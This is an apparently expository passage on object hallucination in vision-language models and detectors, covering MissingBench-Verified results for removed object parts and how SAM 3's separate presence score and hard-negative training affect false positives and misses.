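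For a bird detector that always uses the same question, $u$ is the same for every image. With a fixed $\alpha$, the corrected score is positive exactly when $m > \alpha u/(1+\alpha)$, so the method only moves the threshold. It trades false positives for misses and leaves the ROC curve unchanged. It has more to offer when users ask about many objects, because each name gets its own threshold. (Ren and colleagues also have a version in which $\alpha$ varies with the image.)

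Other researchers try to use a model's internal signals to detect false reports. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that several such methods depend heavily on how late in a caption an object appears, since later objects are more often wrong. A rule that used only this position, adjusted for the caption's length, ranked a false object as more likely to be false than a real one 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% for the best of the seven methods. Position doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because the answer always comes in the same place.

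### Objects with a part removed

Expectations may be strongest for parts that an object almost always has. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs and checked the edits by eye. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

On the original photographs, the models reported the part as visible in 93.2% to 98.3% of cases. On the edited photographs, where the part was missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly answered "not visible" most often, in 75.4% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 44.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the missing part "hard to see" in 39.8% of the edited photographs, while Qwen 3.5 Flash called it clearly visible in 51.7%.

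Several remedies helped less than one might expect:

- **A second opinion:** The researchers gave the models a simulated detector result saying that it had not found the part. This helped some models a lot. Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48.3% to 73.7% when it received the result after its first answer. But only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview exceeded 80%, and a few models did slightly worse.
- **Image tools:** Letting three models crop the image or change its contrast made little difference.
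- **More reasoning:** GPT-5.2 did no better when it reasoned for longer.

The simulated result came with low confidence, meant to show that the detector had found nothing. A model could reasonably have taken this to mean that the result was unreliable, so the test may exaggerate how strongly models resist good evidence. The researchers also chose the photographs by hand to expose this problem. There were only 118, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and small differences between the models could be due to chance.

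Guo and colleagues also tested two open-vocabulary detectors, which failed differently. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 correctly gave no detection for most of the removed parts, but it missed some real ones. When the researchers lowered the threshold to find more real parts, it mistook another hole for a missing drain hole. YOLOE reported almost none of the removed parts, but it found only about 70% of the real ones even at a threshold of 0.01. These errors seem to come from trouble recognising the parts rather than from a strong expectation that they would be there.

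### SAM 3's separate presence decision

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase. It considers 200 candidate objects in each image. Earlier detectors of this type gave each candidate a score that had to cover both whether the object was present and where it was. SAM 3 has one output, the presence score, that estimates whether the object appears anywhere in the image. Each candidate's final score is

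$$P(\text{candidate matches} \mid \text{object present}) \times P(\text{object present}).$$

The model reports only candidates that score at least 0.5. If the presence score is 0.4, no candidate can reach that threshold, however well one small region matches the phrase. The developers trained the presence score on images with and without the object, but trained the candidates' own scores only on images that contained it.

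They separated the two decisions because recognising an object often depends on the whole scene, while locating it depends on local detail. Separating them should prevent some false positives from isolated regions. But a score that uses the whole scene could also be high for an absent object that usually occurs in such scenes. The design may also make it easier for an attacker to cause misses, since they can hide every bird in an image by lowering one score instead of 200.

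#### Choosing phrases that are nearly right

SAM 3's training includes hard negatives, which discourage it from relying on plausible scenes. Rowley and colleagues found theirs by searching through images, but SAM 3's developers kept the image and searched for phrases:

1. Start with a phrase that correctly describes an object in the photograph, such as "gray Siamese cat".
2. Find related phrases in a large graph of concepts, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", or have a language model suggest similar-looking things.
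3. Run the current version of SAM 3 with each phrase, and discard any for which it reports nothing.
4. Keep a phrase if the reported region largely overlaps the original object.

The overlap matters because the photograph might also contain a real Chihuahua. If SAM 3 outlines the Siamese cat when given the name "Chihuahua", it has made a mistake.

To measure the presence decision, the developers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

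$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count correct "present" and "absent" answers, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ misses. It is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. The table shows the effect of hard negatives in a smaller version of the model.

| Hard negatives per image | Presence decision | Locating objects | Combined score |
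|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

Hard negatives made the model much better at deciding whether an object was present but hardly changed how well it located objects. Most of the benefit came from the first five hard negatives per image.

In a separate experiment, adding the presence score raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82. The score for locating objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4, but the combined score rose from 50.7 to 52.2. The two experiments used different training runs, so their figures are not directly comparable. However, hard negatives seem to have contributed much more than the presence score.

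SAM 3 is still worse than people at deciding whether an object is present, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.94. Replacing its presence score with the output of a separate vision-language model, fine-tuned to check for missed objects, raised the correlation to 0.86. The developers also report that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised objects, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones.

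#### When the presence score causes misses

Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that the presence score can also reject objects that are present. In photographs of glass and other transparent objects, SAM 3 detected something in 93% of the images when prompted with "glass" but in only 1% when prompted with "see-through object". In photographs of camouflaged animals, it detected something 67% of the time when prompted with the animal's name but only 6% of the time when prompted with "camouflaged animal".

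SAM 3 also produces a map of which pixels match the phrase. Before the presence score was applied, this map covered roughly the same area for "see-through object" as for "glass". The model had therefore located the glass, but its presence score kept it from reporting the glass.

Setting the presence score to 1 recovers many of these objects, but the model can no longer use that score to reject absent ones. Wu and colleagues instead trained a new presence output on photographs that people had checked to confirm the named object was absent. They also cite CAFE, a study that found SAM 3 often outlines an object accurately when given a misleading phrase. SAM 3 can therefore both miss objects that are present and accept ones that are absent, and changing the wording may replace one error with the other.

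### How these failures compare with false positives on noise

False positives on noise come from chance patterns in the pixels. When a vision-language model wrongly reports a chair beside an empty table, the pixels may be ordinary, and the error comes from the name in the question and the rest of the scene. The errors on POPE, on replaced objects and on removed parts mostly seem to have this second cause.

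Both kinds of false positive tend to concentrate on a few objects, but apparently for different reasons. The objects that Li and colleagues' models falsely reported were mostly common in the training data. Frequency in the training data does not explain which answers Geirhos and colleagues found to be most frequent under heavy noise.

Confident answers without an image are more like false positives on noise. In both cases, the model's input has no information about the object, and the model may never have been trained to respond correctly. But a missing image has no pixels that could match a template by chance, so the answer must come from the question or from whatever the model represents internally in place of an image.

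In a third kind of error, the model responds to a real object that resembles the named one. OWLv2's mistake about the drain hole and SAM 3's hard negatives both involve this error, which is closer to the near misses in early face detection.

A low false-positive rate on noise would be weak evidence of how a model handles a plausible but absent object. Noise contains no related objects, such as a table that makes a chair seem likely, so a model could reject every noise image and still do badly on POPE. A model could also do well on POPE and still report objects in noise, because POPE uses only real photographs.
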